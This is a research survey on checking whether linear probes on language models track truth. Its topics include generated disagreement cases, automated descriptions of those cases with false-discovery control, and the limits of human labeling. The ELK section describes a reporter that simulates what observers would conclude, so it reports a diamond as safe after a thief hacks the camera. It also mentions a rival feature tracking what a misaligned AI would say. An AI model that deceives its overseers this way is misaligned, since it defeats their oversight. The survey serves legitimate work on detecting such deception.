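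The other task in the table tests whether a model forgets a preference that the user mentioned earlier, such as a dietary restriction. The figures are averages over the five models. The reinforcement learning figures are based on whichever of two versions did better on each model.

| Source of the test messages | Model retracts a correct answer | Model forgets a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmark | 4% | 25% |
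| Prompted generator | 2% | 8% |
| Generator trained on past conversations | 10% | 0% |
| Generator trained by reinforcement learning | 45% | 19% |

Reinforcement learning made a large difference on retractions and took only a few thousand queries to the tested model. But on forgotten preferences, the existing benchmark did better, mainly because it still worked well on three of the five models. A good set of existing questions is therefore worth trying before training a generator.

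The trained generators tended to settle on one pattern. For retractions, the pattern was an interruption claiming that the model had just said something wrong, and it worked 51.6% of the time. When a generator wrote more than one message, it often repeated itself word for word until Huang and colleagues penalized word sequences shared by consecutive messages.

They also had the generator name a strategy before writing each message. In a test on one model, this raised the success rate from about 40% to almost 80%. A generator for truth probes could likewise name the strategy "a fact that contradicts people's mental maps" before writing the statement about Rome. The repetition penalty could then apply to the strategy as well as the wording.

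### Generators compared with token-level search

| Method | Naturalness | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted generator | Readable sentences | Differences that somebody has guessed | A few hundred probe scores |
| Loop with scores | Readable sentences | The original guess and whatever the scores suggest | More scores and a person's time each round |
| Trained generator | Readable if the clarity check works | Potentially wide, but narrow without a repetition penalty | Thousands of scores, plus training |
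| Token-level search | Often not a sentence | Includes differences that nobody can describe | Tens of thousands of texts per run, plus gradients |

A full run of EPO, a token-level search method, takes only a few minutes, which is probably less than training a generator would take. Working out whether the results mean anything takes longer.

Going by the ContextBench results, a generator is the natural place to start if the researcher can describe the suspected difference between the probes in a sentence. If several guesses have produced no statements that split the probes, a token-level search may find one that suggests a better guess.

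### Differences the generator doesn't think of

A generator can only write about differences it can represent, and it writes about some far more often than others. Zhang and colleagues found that their three generators differed in style and in the topics they wrote about most, so they used all three. They also drew pairs of values at random, which made the generators write about combinations they might otherwise have left out. For truth probes, the researcher could draw a random encyclopedia topic and a random sentence form for each request. Some topics will still be missing. Zhang and colleagues' collection had too few requests about serious biological and chemical risks because the generators often refused to write them.

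Two generators can give a rough idea of how much a search has missed. Suppose one finds 12 kinds of disagreement, the other finds 10, and 8 kinds are on both lists. If the generators search independently and every kind is equally easy to find, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they have found 14 kinds, so about one should be left to find. But generators trained on much the same text are likely to miss the same kinds, so the true total could be far higher than 15.

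A generator may also misrepresent what people believe. In one AdaTest experiment, progressives and conservatives wrote political statements they would feel comfortable posting, then did the same in the role of someone from the other side. Raters from the side being represented accepted the statements about twice as often when the writer belonged to that side. A language model that writes "statements most people believe" is also imitating other people's views, so it makes sense to check a sample against survey data.

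### Why the generator's own labels are not enough

When a language model is prompted for true statements, each one comes labeled as true, but using those labels to choose between the probes can favor the wrong one, even if the model is very accurate. Suppose it writes 1,000 statements that are meant to be true, and 20 of them are popular errors from its training text. Probe A, which tracks truth, scores 15 of those errors as false, while probe B, which tracks common belief, scores them as true. On the 980 correct statements, the probes disagree only five times, and A is right each time. The labels therefore favor B in 15 of these disagreements and A in five, although A is right in all of them.

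The generator's labels are 98% accurate overall, but the search for disagreement picked out its mistakes, so the labels are wrong on 15 of the 20 cases where the probes disagree. Scored against those labels, B would beat A 15 to 5, although A is right on all 20.

The generator may also share mistakes with the probed model, especially if they are the same model or come from the same developer. If both represent a popular error as true, a probe that tracks what the model represents as true will agree with the belief probe on that statement. Asking the generator for popular errors doesn't help, because it will list only the ones it recognizes as errors.

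Using several models as judges is only a partial solution. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, all three generators were also among the twelve tested models, and one of them, Claude 4 Opus, also wrote the scales for scoring the answers. The three models that judged compliance with OpenAI's specification agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. Most of their disagreements came from ambiguous wording in the specification, so they might agree more often about plain facts. But they could also agree on a false statement if they had learned the same popular error from the same kinds of text.

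It is safer to use the generator's labels only to sort statements into batches. A person should then check each statement on which the probes disagree against a source, without seeing the generator's intended label or the probes' scores.

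## How can one say in words what the disagreement cases have in common?

A successful search can produce hundreds of statements on which two probes give firm opposite answers. A researcher can learn which probe is right more often by labelling a sample of them as true or false. To learn what kind of statement divides the probes, she also needs a description in words, such as "would surprise most people" or "contains a negation".

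She can start by sorting the cases into A-true statements, which probe A scores as true and probe B scores as false, and B-true statements, which get the opposite scores. She then looks for a description that fits one group more often than the other. Like the search itself, this requires no truth labels. It also filters out accidents of the search. If every case is about planets because the search started from a sentence about Venus, "is about planets" fits both groups equally, so she can discard it. To answer the separate question of where the probes disagree at all, she can compare both groups with statements on which the probes agree.

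### Proposing descriptions and checking them

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) used two language models to describe how two groups of texts differ. The proposer, a version of GPT-3, read five texts from each group and completed a sentence about how the groups differ. Repeating this with different samples gave 60 descriptions. A description based on ten texts may fit only those ten, so a second model, the verifier, checked each description on 400 random pairs with one text from each group. The method then ranked the descriptions by how often they fit the text from the intended group.

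Researchers tested the method on 54 datasets that people had already described. With a smaller GPT-3 and no fine-tuning or verifier, the top five descriptions included one close to the human description for 7% of the datasets. Adding fine-tuning and a verifier raised this to 61%, and using the largest GPT-3 raised it to 76%. For one dataset, SUBJ, the method's description was better than the accepted one. People had used SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences, but the method described the two groups as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries, the sources its creators had used. A truth probe could be mislabeled in the same way.

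A later version, by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, also tells the proposer what the user wants to learn. Let T(h, x) be the certainty, from 0 to 1, that description h fits text x. For the two groups of disagreement cases, their measure is

V(h) = average T(h, x) over A-true cases − average T(h, x) over B-true cases

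They set aside half of the texts for testing, asked three crowdworkers to judge each fit, and used a t-test to check whether V was above zero. On 300 artificial problems with a known answer and a more obvious distractor, GPT-4 found the answer 27% of the time, compared with 15% without the user's goal and 8% without the verifier. The models are old and the test is strict, since only one description per problem counts as correct, but the gain from checking is large.

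A model can also estimate V, which is much cheaper than paying crowdworkers. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the crowdworkers', but they were higher for all five discoveries that the paper presents in detail, and at least double for four of them. Part of the gap probably comes from selection, since the model's estimates came from the same half of the texts used to generate the descriptions.

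One of the five resembles the problem of rival probes. Zhong and colleagues trained two classifiers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then compared the inputs that only the first got right with those that only the second got right. Crowdworkers judged that the description "has an informal tone" fit one group more often, with a V of only 0.08. The difference was statistically significant but leaves most of the disagreements unexplained.

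### An example with 200 cases

Suppose a search has found 100 A-true and 100 B-true cases. The researcher gives half of each group to a proposer, which returns three descriptions, and then checks those descriptions on the other half. All the numbers are invented. The p-value is the chance of a difference between the groups at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, if the description really fit both groups equally often.

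| Description | Fits A-true cases | Fits B-true cases | V | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would surprise most people | 36 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 0.54 | below 0.0000001 |
| Contains a negation | 17 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 0.18 | 0.019 |
| Mentions a number | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Trying several descriptions gives luck several chances. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Zhong and colleagues used in 2023, limits the false discovery rate, meaning the expected share of accepted descriptions that are wrong. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one that satisfies

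p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × 0.05 / 3

and accepts everything up to that point. The limits here are 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05, so the researcher accepts "would surprise most people" and "contains a negation".

The 3 in the formula has to be the number of descriptions she tested, including any she doesn't report. If these were the best three of 60 she tried on the same 100 cases, the second limit would be 0.0017, and only "would surprise most people" would pass. Among 60 useless descriptions, about three would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

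Skipping the correction can be costly. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested several methods in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behavior, and found false discovery rates of roughly 0.4 to 0.95. They brought the rate down to about their target of 0.1 by testing each pattern on new queries and converting its p-value to an e-value:

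E = κ · p^(κ−1), with κ fixed in advance between 0 and 1

With K descriptions and a target rate of α, the procedure accepts the k descriptions with the largest e-values, for the largest k at which k · E₍ₖ₎ / K is at least 1/α. Its guarantee holds no matter how strongly the tests depend on one another, which is useful because descriptions of the same cases often overlap. However, it made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. In the example, with κ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, "contains a negation" has an e-value of 3.6. That gives 2 × 3.6 / 3 = 2.4, well below the required 20, so the procedure accepts only "would surprise most people". Madras and colleagues developed a method called DISCO that recovers some of the lost discoveries by adjusting to the number of patterns actually tested.

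A real difference between the groups can be a by-product of another difference. Surprising truths often deny a common misconception, as "Bats are not blind" does, so they contain more negations. Suppose that among the surprising statements, 15 of the 36 A-true cases (42%) and 4 of the 9 B-true cases (44%) contain a negation. Among the unsurprising statements, the counts are 2 of 14 (14%) and 4 of 41 (10%). Negation hardly distinguishes the groups once surprise is held fixed, so it is probably not what divides the probes.

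### Starting from sparse autoencoder features

A proposer that reads a few texts at a time will miss patterns that only show up across thousands. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, let statistics find the pattern first and used a language model only to name it. Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts from a text's embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its content. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network behind ContextBench's target features, learns to rewrite that list as a set of features, of which only a few may be active for any one text, and to rebuild the original list from them. The method has three steps:

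1. Train the autoencoder on the embeddings of all the texts, ignoring which group they belong to.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the group from the features, with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. The features that remain are the useful ones.
3. Show a language model texts that activate a feature strongly and weakly, and ask what concept separates them. Generate three answers and keep the one that best predicts the feature on other texts.

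Movva and colleagues proved that a faithful description of a predictive feature must be predictive too. In the present setting, let S be the share of A-true cases among texts that have a property, minus the share among texts that lack it (ignoring the sign). Then

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − [1 − min(precision, recall)] / c

Precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active. The constant c is the share of texts where the feature is inactive or the share that the description doesn't fit, whichever is smaller. If S(feature) is 0.60, precision is 0.90, recall is 0.85 and c is 0.95, the description's S is at least 0.44.

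HypotheSAEs produced 20 descriptions for each of three datasets, which were news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress. On new texts, 45 of the 60 descriptions were significant after a strict correction, compared with at most 24 for any of three rival methods. To count, a description had to add something that the other 19 for its dataset didn't. For the speeches, the method took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while the most expensive rival took 15 hours and cost about $70. However, a language model judged which texts fit each description. One rival predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, but with descriptions like "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restate the rating. A proposer used on probe disagreements could make the same mistake by describing the A-true cases as "true statements".

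Two hundred cases are too few to train an autoencoder, but the training doesn't use group labels, so a researcher can train one on her whole pool of statements or use an existing one. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took an existing autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B with 61,521 labeled features and subtracted how often each feature appeared in one set of texts from how often it appeared in another. This found larger differences than asking a language model to compare the texts, and the language model cost two to eight times as much. With that many features, about 3,000 would pass an uncorrected 0.05 test by chance, so the held-out cases are essential.

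*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to select features while accounting for categories the researcher chooses, such as topic. For probes, sentence form would be a good category to choose, since accounting for it would automatically separate surprise from negation.

### Descriptions that pass the test but miss the cause

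In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) tested a propose-and-verify method on differences they had created. They instructed a copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a particular political outlook, and had a second model describe how the copy's responses differed from the original's. A judge that didn't know which model had written each response then scored new responses against the description.

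Nearly every description passed, on average 34.6 of 35 per persona, but only about 65% named the persona. The others usually named a related, vaguer trait, and they still separated the two models' responses with an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named it. The researchers knew the right answer here, but nobody knows it when comparing two probes, so a description that separates the groups well may still name only a trait related to the real difference.

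Changing the described property and scoring again is a stronger test. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues found that spam messages in one dataset had more hyperlinks than ordinary ones. They then gave a classifier trained on that dataset ten of their own research messages containing links. It classified all ten as spam, but none after they removed the links. A researcher can remove negations from disagreement cases in the same way, using the rewording test for optimized text. She can't make a surprising claim unsurprising without changing the claim itself, so she needs new statements to test that description.

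### Exposing artifacts and directing the search

A description is most immediately useful when it reveals an artifact. Zhong and colleagues' 2022 method returned "contains a negative statement" when given sentences from MultiNLI, the dataset in which words like "never" reveal the label. If that phrase also best described the cases dividing two probes, and held up after rewording, the researcher would suspect the polarity-sensitive direction before labeling any cases for common belief.

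She can also put the description in a generator's prompt as the guess to test, which checks it on statements written after it was proposed. In the example, the description doesn't fit 14 of the 50 A-true cases, because those statements would not surprise most people. Running the method again on cases that don't fit may reveal another difference between the probes, or show that these cases are noise.

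### Descriptions written from activations

Disagreement cases may share something that their wording doesn't show, so one option is to have a language model describe the activations directly. Several methods insert one model's activations into a second model, the verbalizer, and ask it questions about them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the answers contain anything that the input text doesn't already reveal.

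On a common benchmark, whose questions include which currency a country uses, the best method was right 64% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B. The same model was right just as often when it got only the text and the question, with no activations. Ministral-8B did better without activations, at 68% compared with 61%.

Li and colleagues then trained a model on facts about invented people. The verbalizers, which had not seen those facts, got every question about them wrong. When the verbalizer had learned the facts and the other model had not, the best method from the benchmark answered 12% to 45% of questions correctly, depending on the attribute asked about. The other model's activations could not have contained the answers, so the verbalizer was drawing on its own knowledge. These experiments used small models and mostly short factual questions, so larger models or other training might do better.

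A verbalizer's description of an activation as "a common myth" may reflect the verbalizer's own assessment of the sentence rather than what the activation represents. A simple control is to have the same model describe the cases from their text alone. The activations add information only if the description based on them predicts the groups of held-out cases better than the text-only description does.

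### Guessing which probe tracks popular belief

In the example, A scores surprising statements as true and B scores them as false, which suggests that B tracks popular belief. The researcher can test this without truth labels by comparing B's scores with survey data on what people believe. But even if B matches the surveys closely, A may not track truth, since it might instead respond to statements that sound like trivia.

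| Statement | Would surprise most people? | Score of A | Score of B | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford University is older than the Aztec Empire. | Yes | 0.94 | 0.07 | True |
| Finland has more saunas than people. | Yes | 0.92 | 0.06 | False |

Both statements are A-true cases that fit the description. A is the better truth probe on the A-true cases if most of them are like the one about Oxford, and B is better if most are like the one about Finland. V is the same either way, because its formula doesn't use the correct labels. Surprising claims are often surprising because they are false, so the description alone gives little reason to prefer A.

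Some descriptions, such as "repeats a common misconception", require the verifier to judge whether a statement is true or false. The verifier can then make the same mistakes as a generator that labels its own statements. The description "most people would agree with this" avoids the problem because it can be checked against a survey.

The researcher's own impression is no more reliable. If she reads the A-true cases and feels that most are right, she has in effect labeled them without checking, and her mistakes will tend to follow popular belief, as B's scores do. She may also favor A simply because a probe that contradicts popular belief looks more like a truth detector.

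She can still use the description to choose which cases to label. She could draw five surprising A-true cases and five B-true cases that most people would accept, and have someone check each against a source. Suppose the labels match A on eight of the ten. If one of the two probes tracks truth, and that probe and the labeler are each independently wrong 10% of the time, even odds become about 9,000 to 1 in favor of A.

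## When does a rival feature differ from truth only where people cannot check?

A researcher can check a case where a truth probe and a rival probe disagree only if a reliable source covers it or somebody can work out the answer. Researchers can therefore use trusted labels to choose between the probes only on inputs where the probes give firm opposite answers and people can establish the right one. If there are no such inputs, searching for more disagreements won't help, because nobody will be able to label them.

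People need to be able to check only a small share of the cases on which two probes disagree. If a search finds 1,000 such cases and people can settle only 3% of them, that still gives 30 labels, which is usually more than enough to choose between the probes. A researcher can also start with statements that people have already checked and look for ones on which the probes disagree. Checking is therefore a serious obstacle only when people can settle almost none of the disagreements, and whether that happens depends on the rival feature.

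### From easy rivals to hard ones

| Rival feature | Where it differs from truth | Who can supply the label |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood or wording | Likely falsehoods, negated sentences | Almost anyone |
| The expected answer | Known facts in the mouth of a liar | Whoever built the context |
| Common belief | Popular errors, surprising truths | An expert or a reference book |
| An expert's verdict after an hour | Problems that need more time or a better method | Someone with more time, better tools or inside knowledge |
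| The verdict of the best check available | Questions on which that check fails | Nobody |

Likelihood, wording and the expected answer have little to do with how hard a question is. A researcher can therefore take easy facts, negate them or give them to a lying guide, and already know which of the resulting statements are true.

For common belief, D consists of the questions the public gets wrong, some of which experts also get wrong. In 1970, most doctors and most patients blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, so a label from either group would have favored a probe for common belief. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later traced most ulcers to a bacterium, which moved the question into H. D and H still overlap heavily at any given time, because experts can correct the public in almost every field.

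A probe for what an expert would conclude in an hour is harder to distinguish from a truth probe, but some questions that are far too hard for the expert to settle in an hour are still easy to label. In 1644, Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime number, and a mathematician working with a pencil would have had little chance of refuting him in an hour. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that the number is not prime, and in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole presented its factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone can now confirm that it is not prime by multiplying the two factors, which takes a few minutes.

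### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the rival in the bottom row through a story about an AI that guards a diamond. A model called the predictor forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after a given sequence of actions. A component called the reporter takes the predictor's internal state as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Researchers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to answer confidently.

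Two very different reporters fit those labels equally well. The direct translator takes what the predictor represents about the room and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposed solutions, compares the two reporters on a pair of futures with identical videos:

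| What happens | What the video shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | The diamond | Yes | No |

A person who has only the video would mislabel the theft, but someone with more information may label it correctly. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer happens to look for three others and finds nothing wrong. The operator's label, "no", counts against a reporter that simulates the observer. The case was already in D, and the operator's inside knowledge also puts it in H.

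A better simulator passes this test by checking for all 100 flaws, as a very patient person could. Christiano and colleagues then strengthen the check, for example with AI assistants that help people do science, and after each improvement they describe a simulator that uses everything the new check provides. The last simulator draws the best conclusions it can from the best model of the world that people could understand. If the AI exploits a physical effect outside that model, this simulator will report that the diamond is safe, and nobody will be able to label the case correctly.

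### Why labels cannot catch this rival

The argument has three premises:

1. On every question that people's best check can settle, the rival gives the same verdict as the check.
2. On those questions, the check's verdict is true.
3. Trusted labels come only from that check.

It follows that the rival never disagrees with truth on a question that has a trusted label, so the two differ only on questions that people cannot check. They need not differ on all of those questions, because people's best guess may happen to be correct.

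Real checks sometimes break premise 2, which favors the simulator. Suppose the best check gives a wrong verdict on 10 of 1,000 questions. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a perfect truth probe matches 990, so the 10 labels on which they disagree all favor the simulator. A researcher who assumes a 1% error rate would multiply the odds in the simulator's favor by 99 for each of those 10 labels. To reduce this problem, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing only answers that people are confident are wrong, and training an AI to point out how the labeler might be mistaken. Careless slips matter less because repeating the check fixes them, and we wouldn't expect a simulator to reproduce them.

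Premise 1 is false for every other rival in the table. Common belief differs from the best check on thousands of questions, and even the verdict a careful expert reaches in an hour differs from it on some. The claim that disagreements occur only where people cannot judge can therefore be true only of a rival that matches the best check everywhere that check works.

A model's version of the best check would probably be inexact, so a search could find statements on which it differs from the real check. If it differs on one checkable statement in 1,000, a probe that tracks it exactly would make about 100 errors in a pool of 100,000 checked statements. But if a truth probe is wrong on a different 100 statements, the two probes disagree on 200, and each matches the label on half of them. The researcher would then know that the probes are about equally accurate on checkable statements, but would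 have no evidence about which to trust on statements people cannot check.

### Does a model have reason to represent it?

Burns argued that a model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features, because most of them would be of little use to it. Common belief is clearly useful for predicting text, since people state their beliefs and act on them in almost every kind of writing. The result of the best possible check is much less useful, because few writers have carried out such a check and most of what they write depends on what they think.

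That verdict may also be hard to compute without computing the truth. Many checks involve measuring something, which a model cannot do while it processes a sentence, so it can predict the result only if it already represents the answer. The rival would then take more computation than the truth, because the model would also have to estimate whether people could discover the truth. This doesn't apply when the evidence is in the model's input, as with the video of the vault, because a model can compute what people would conclude from the video without computing what happened to the diamond.

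A model trained to predict human writing benefits from modeling human judgment. For example, predicting the verdict in a report of a criminal trial requires modeling what the jury made of the evidence, and the jury may be wrong about who committed the crime. One reader suggested to Burns that a model might represent what the most accurate writers would say instead of what is true. Burns thought this likely by default in many settings. He expected truth to give better predictions in some other settings, such as a list of questions too hard for humans, each followed by its correct answer. He also guessed that the models of 2022 might represent only something like "what a human would say". If so, no search of their activations would have found a separate feature for truth.

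Training on human ratings strengthens this worry because it rewards whatever the raters accept. If developers give the raters more time and better tools, fewer errors will earn a reward, and H will grow. But the rewarded answer will also move closer to the best available check's verdict. Better oversight could therefore strengthen the incentive for a model to represent that verdict, which is the one rival people cannot detect by improving oversight.

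The kind of classifier that reads the activations also matters. Christiano and colleagues' reporter is a trained network that can do its own reasoning, so it could learn to simulate people from the training labels even if the predictor never does. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it can pick up the human verdict only if the model has already worked it out. Christiano and colleagues were looking for any plausible way a training method could fail, and did not claim that this failure was the likely one.

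They give a reason why it might become more likely. Simulating a person takes about the same amount of machinery however large the predictor is, but translation can get harder as the predictor's concepts become less like human ones. If the predictor represents a room as atoms, even the number of people in it becomes a complicated function of the predictor's internal state. However, a translator can reuse results the predictor has already computed, while a simulator has to start from the video. Christiano and colleagues left open whether that advantage could be made large enough to favor the translator.

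For a linear probe on a model trained mostly to predict text, common belief seems a much more likely rival to truth than a feature that exactly matches people's best check. For a model trained heavily on careful experts' ratings, the likely rival is closer to the best check, and the overlap between D and H could be small.

### Burns's test on questions beyond human reach

Burns proposed a way to tell human opinion from a model's belief without labels. The researcher picks questions that only a superhuman model can answer. Because people don't know the answers, a probe for human opinion should score these questions near 0.5, while a probe for the model's belief should score them near 0 or 1.

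Suppose a future model predicts the properties of chemicals better than any chemist, and it reads the statement "This compound melts below 200 °C" about a compound that nobody has made. The human-opinion probe might give the statement 0.5 and the belief probe 0.96. These are not opposite answers, so the statement isn't a disagreement case and lies outside H. The test uses the difference in confidence instead of a label. It could even distinguish truth from a feature that tracks the result of the best available check, since that check also leaves the question open.

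#### When people are confident and wrong

People are sometimes sure about questions they cannot judge. Someone watching the hacked camera sees a diamond and has no reason to doubt it, so a human-opinion probe would be confident too. When another reader raised this problem, Burns answered that researchers can use only questions on which people know they have no opinion. That is a good answer if the aim is to choose between two probes, because a probe that fails on questions about unmade compounds is also a poor choice for the vault, where its failure would not have shown.

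A rival can also give definite answers where people are unsure. The Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that picks one of the situations a person would think possible, using details of the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness, and answers as if that situation were real. If people would give a compound a 50% chance of melting below 200 °C, this reporter answers with a firm "yes" for about half of such compounds and a firm "no" for the rest. The Center raised it as an objection to rewarding reporters whose answers vary between situations with the same video, but it would also pass Burns's test.

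Rewording the question may expose this reporter. If it makes a fresh pick for each wording, its answers to five versions of a 50/50 question will all match only one time in 16, while a model's belief should stay the same. The check fails if the pick depends only on details that rewording doesn't change.

Burns noted that a model might represent what a misaligned AI would say. His test would miss this rival, because such an AI would have confident answers to superhuman questions. He sketched a separate test for it, based on the idea that a simulated liar has to keep track of its lies.

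#### When the model doesn't know either

The test also needs questions that the model can answer. Suppose the model can answer only 50 of 1,000 questions that no expert can answer. A truth probe scores those 50 at 0.95 or 0.05 and the other 950 at about 0.5. Its average distance from 0.5 is only 0.0225, almost as small as a human-opinion probe's. Counting the scores far from 0.5 works better, because it gives 50 for the truth probe and none for the human-opinion probe.

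If neither probe gives any confident scores, the result is hard to interpret, because both probes may track human opinion or the model may not have any of the answers. The researcher cannot first select questions the model answers correctly, because nobody has the correct answers to compare with the model's.

#### When the probe is badly calibrated

A human-opinion probe can give scores near 0 or 1 just because its weights are too large. Suppose its weighted sum for the melting-point statement is −0.3, which the sigmoid turns into 0.43. Multiplying all the weights by ten changes the sum to −3 and the score to 0.05. The probe still tracks human opinion, but its score now looks like a truth probe's. Similarly, a truth probe can give scores near 0.5 because its weights are too small.

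Calibrating both probes on ordinary labeled statements sets the scale for those statements, but nobody can confirm that the same scale is right for questions without answers. Mallen and colleagues calibrated their unsupervised probes with Platt scaling, which replaces the raw score s with σ(as + b) and uses labels to choose a and b. When a is positive, this preserves the ranking of the scores and therefore the AUROC. Their AUROC figures for hard questions therefore don't show whether a probe's scores on those questions are near 0.5, as Burns's test requires.

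A useful control is a statement whose truth neither people nor the model can know, such as a claim that a coin nobody saw landed heads. The scores below are invented, and the overconfident probe is the human-opinion probe with its weights multiplied by ten.

| Statement | Truth probe | Human-opinion probe | Overconfident opinion probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
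| The unseen coin landed heads up. | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| This unmade compound melts below 200 °C. | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

The overconfident probe passes Burns's test on the compound but fails on the coin. A researcher would want hundreds of unknowable statements, including some about chemistry, because a probe may be well calibrated on coin tosses but badly calibrated on technical language. If the model has no information about the compound, the truth probe's column would look much like the human-opinion column, and the control could not fix that.

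### Questions just past the limit of checking

No experiment can measure a probe's accuracy on questions that nobody can answer, so Mallen and colleagues used hard but checkable questions as a stand-in. For addition, they measured difficulty by the size of the smaller of the two numbers.

The 75% recovery reported earlier for Bob's hardest questions is an average across datasets, and the results varied widely. The best method recovered 88% of the gap on multiplication and 81% on addition, but only 49% on subtraction and 40% on science exam questions. In all these tests the rival was Bob's systematic error, which anyone with a calculator or an answer key can catch. The results are evidence that a probe can keep tracking truth as questions get harder, but they don't show whether it would do so against a rival that agrees with the best check people can make.

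Unsupervised methods need no labels, so a researcher could also fit them directly on questions that people cannot answer. In the closest comparison in these experiments, CCS recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues fitted it only on Alice's easy questions, but just 15% when they fitted it on all the questions from both characters. They got this result even with correct labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true".

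Another approach is to follow a series of similar cases across the edge of H. In the Alignment Research Center's example, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. A human simulator reports the theft on the first nine attempts but reports that the diamond is safe on the tenth, while a direct translator gives nearly the same answer on the ninth and tenth.

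The sudden change is suspicious even though people cannot label the tenth case from the video. However, a sudden change in a probe's answer can be correct, since adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but reverses its truth. The test therefore works only for a series in which people have good reason to think the truth stays the same.

Some questions outside H today will enter it later. A researcher can score open scientific questions now, store the scores, and label the questions when results arrive. In the chemistry example, the label arrives once somebody makes the compound and melts it. Such labels can catch a probe that tracks what people would conclude from today's best check, but not one that tracks what people will conclude later. Questions that nobody settles never get labels.

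## What happens when the person asked cannot judge the case?

The person asked may not be able to answer a question, even if someone else could. Eric Baum and Kevin Lang ran into this problem in 1992, when they tried to build a classifier for handwritten digits by asking people about computer-generated images. Their classifier did worse than a boundary drawn halfway between two labeled digits.

### Images between a 4 and a 7

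Their method looked for a linear classifier. It starts from one real image of each digit and blends them:

x(t) = (1 − t) · x₄ + t · x₇

At t = 0 the image is the 4, and at t = 1 it is the 7. If somebody calls the image at t = 0.5 a 4, the change must lie between t = 0.5 and t = 1, so the next question is about t = 0.75. Each correct answer halves the remaining range. People find the questions harder as the search goes on, because the images get closer to the point where a 4 turns into a 7. In an earlier study, Baum and Lang had taken the labels from a known neural network, which can classify any input, however strange.

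*Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) reports that Baum and Lang expected people to make many errors if they had to type a label for each blend. Instead, people scanned through the images with a mouse and clicked on one that seemed "right at the edge of recognizability". Baum and Lang compared the resulting classifiers with five alternatives. Three standard training methods that used more real digits did better, as did the boundary halfway between the two starting images, which required no further answers. Only a randomly tilted boundary through the midpoint did worse.

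Baum and Lang concluded that the question was beyond human competence. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe a typical query as a random-looking blur between a 5 and a 7, and say that people's answers were very inconsistent. They add that cognitive psychologists usually find the same inconsistency when they ask people exactly where a concept ends.

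Many researchers took the result as evidence that asking people about invented examples doesn't work in practice. Bary disagrees, arguing first that finding the boundary between two digits is an unnatural task and other questions would suit people better, and second that the method relied on people's answers without drawing any more real digits. The second objection may explain why the three standard methods won, but it can't explain why the method lost to the halfway boundary, which didn't use more digits either. The first is more convincing, because the experiment tested only one odd kind of question.

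A search for disagreement between truth probes can produce similar questions if it returns garbled text. But two probes can also confidently disagree about a clear statement, such as "Venus is hotter than Mercury", which is plainly true. The digit experiment is a reason to reject unclear text before it reaches a labeler, but it provides little evidence about clear statements of fact.

### Asking about small changes to real examples

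One remedy is to ask only about examples close to real ones. Bary builds on a 2012 proposal by Pranjal Awasthi, Vitaly Feldman and Varun Kanade for such questions, called local queries. If each example is a list of n yes-or-no features, a query is q-local when it differs from some training example in at most q features. With q = 0 the learner can ask only about its training examples, and with q = n it can ask about any example.

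Bary studied q = 1. Suppose the hidden rule is "features 1 and 2, or features 3 and 4", and the learner has a positive example with only features 1 and 2 present. It changes one feature at a time:

| Change | New label | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Remove feature 1 | Negative | Feature 1 belongs to the condition |
| Remove feature 2 | Negative | Feature 2 belongs to the condition |
| Add feature 3 | Positive | Feature 3 does not |
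| Add feature 4 | Positive | Feature 4 does not |

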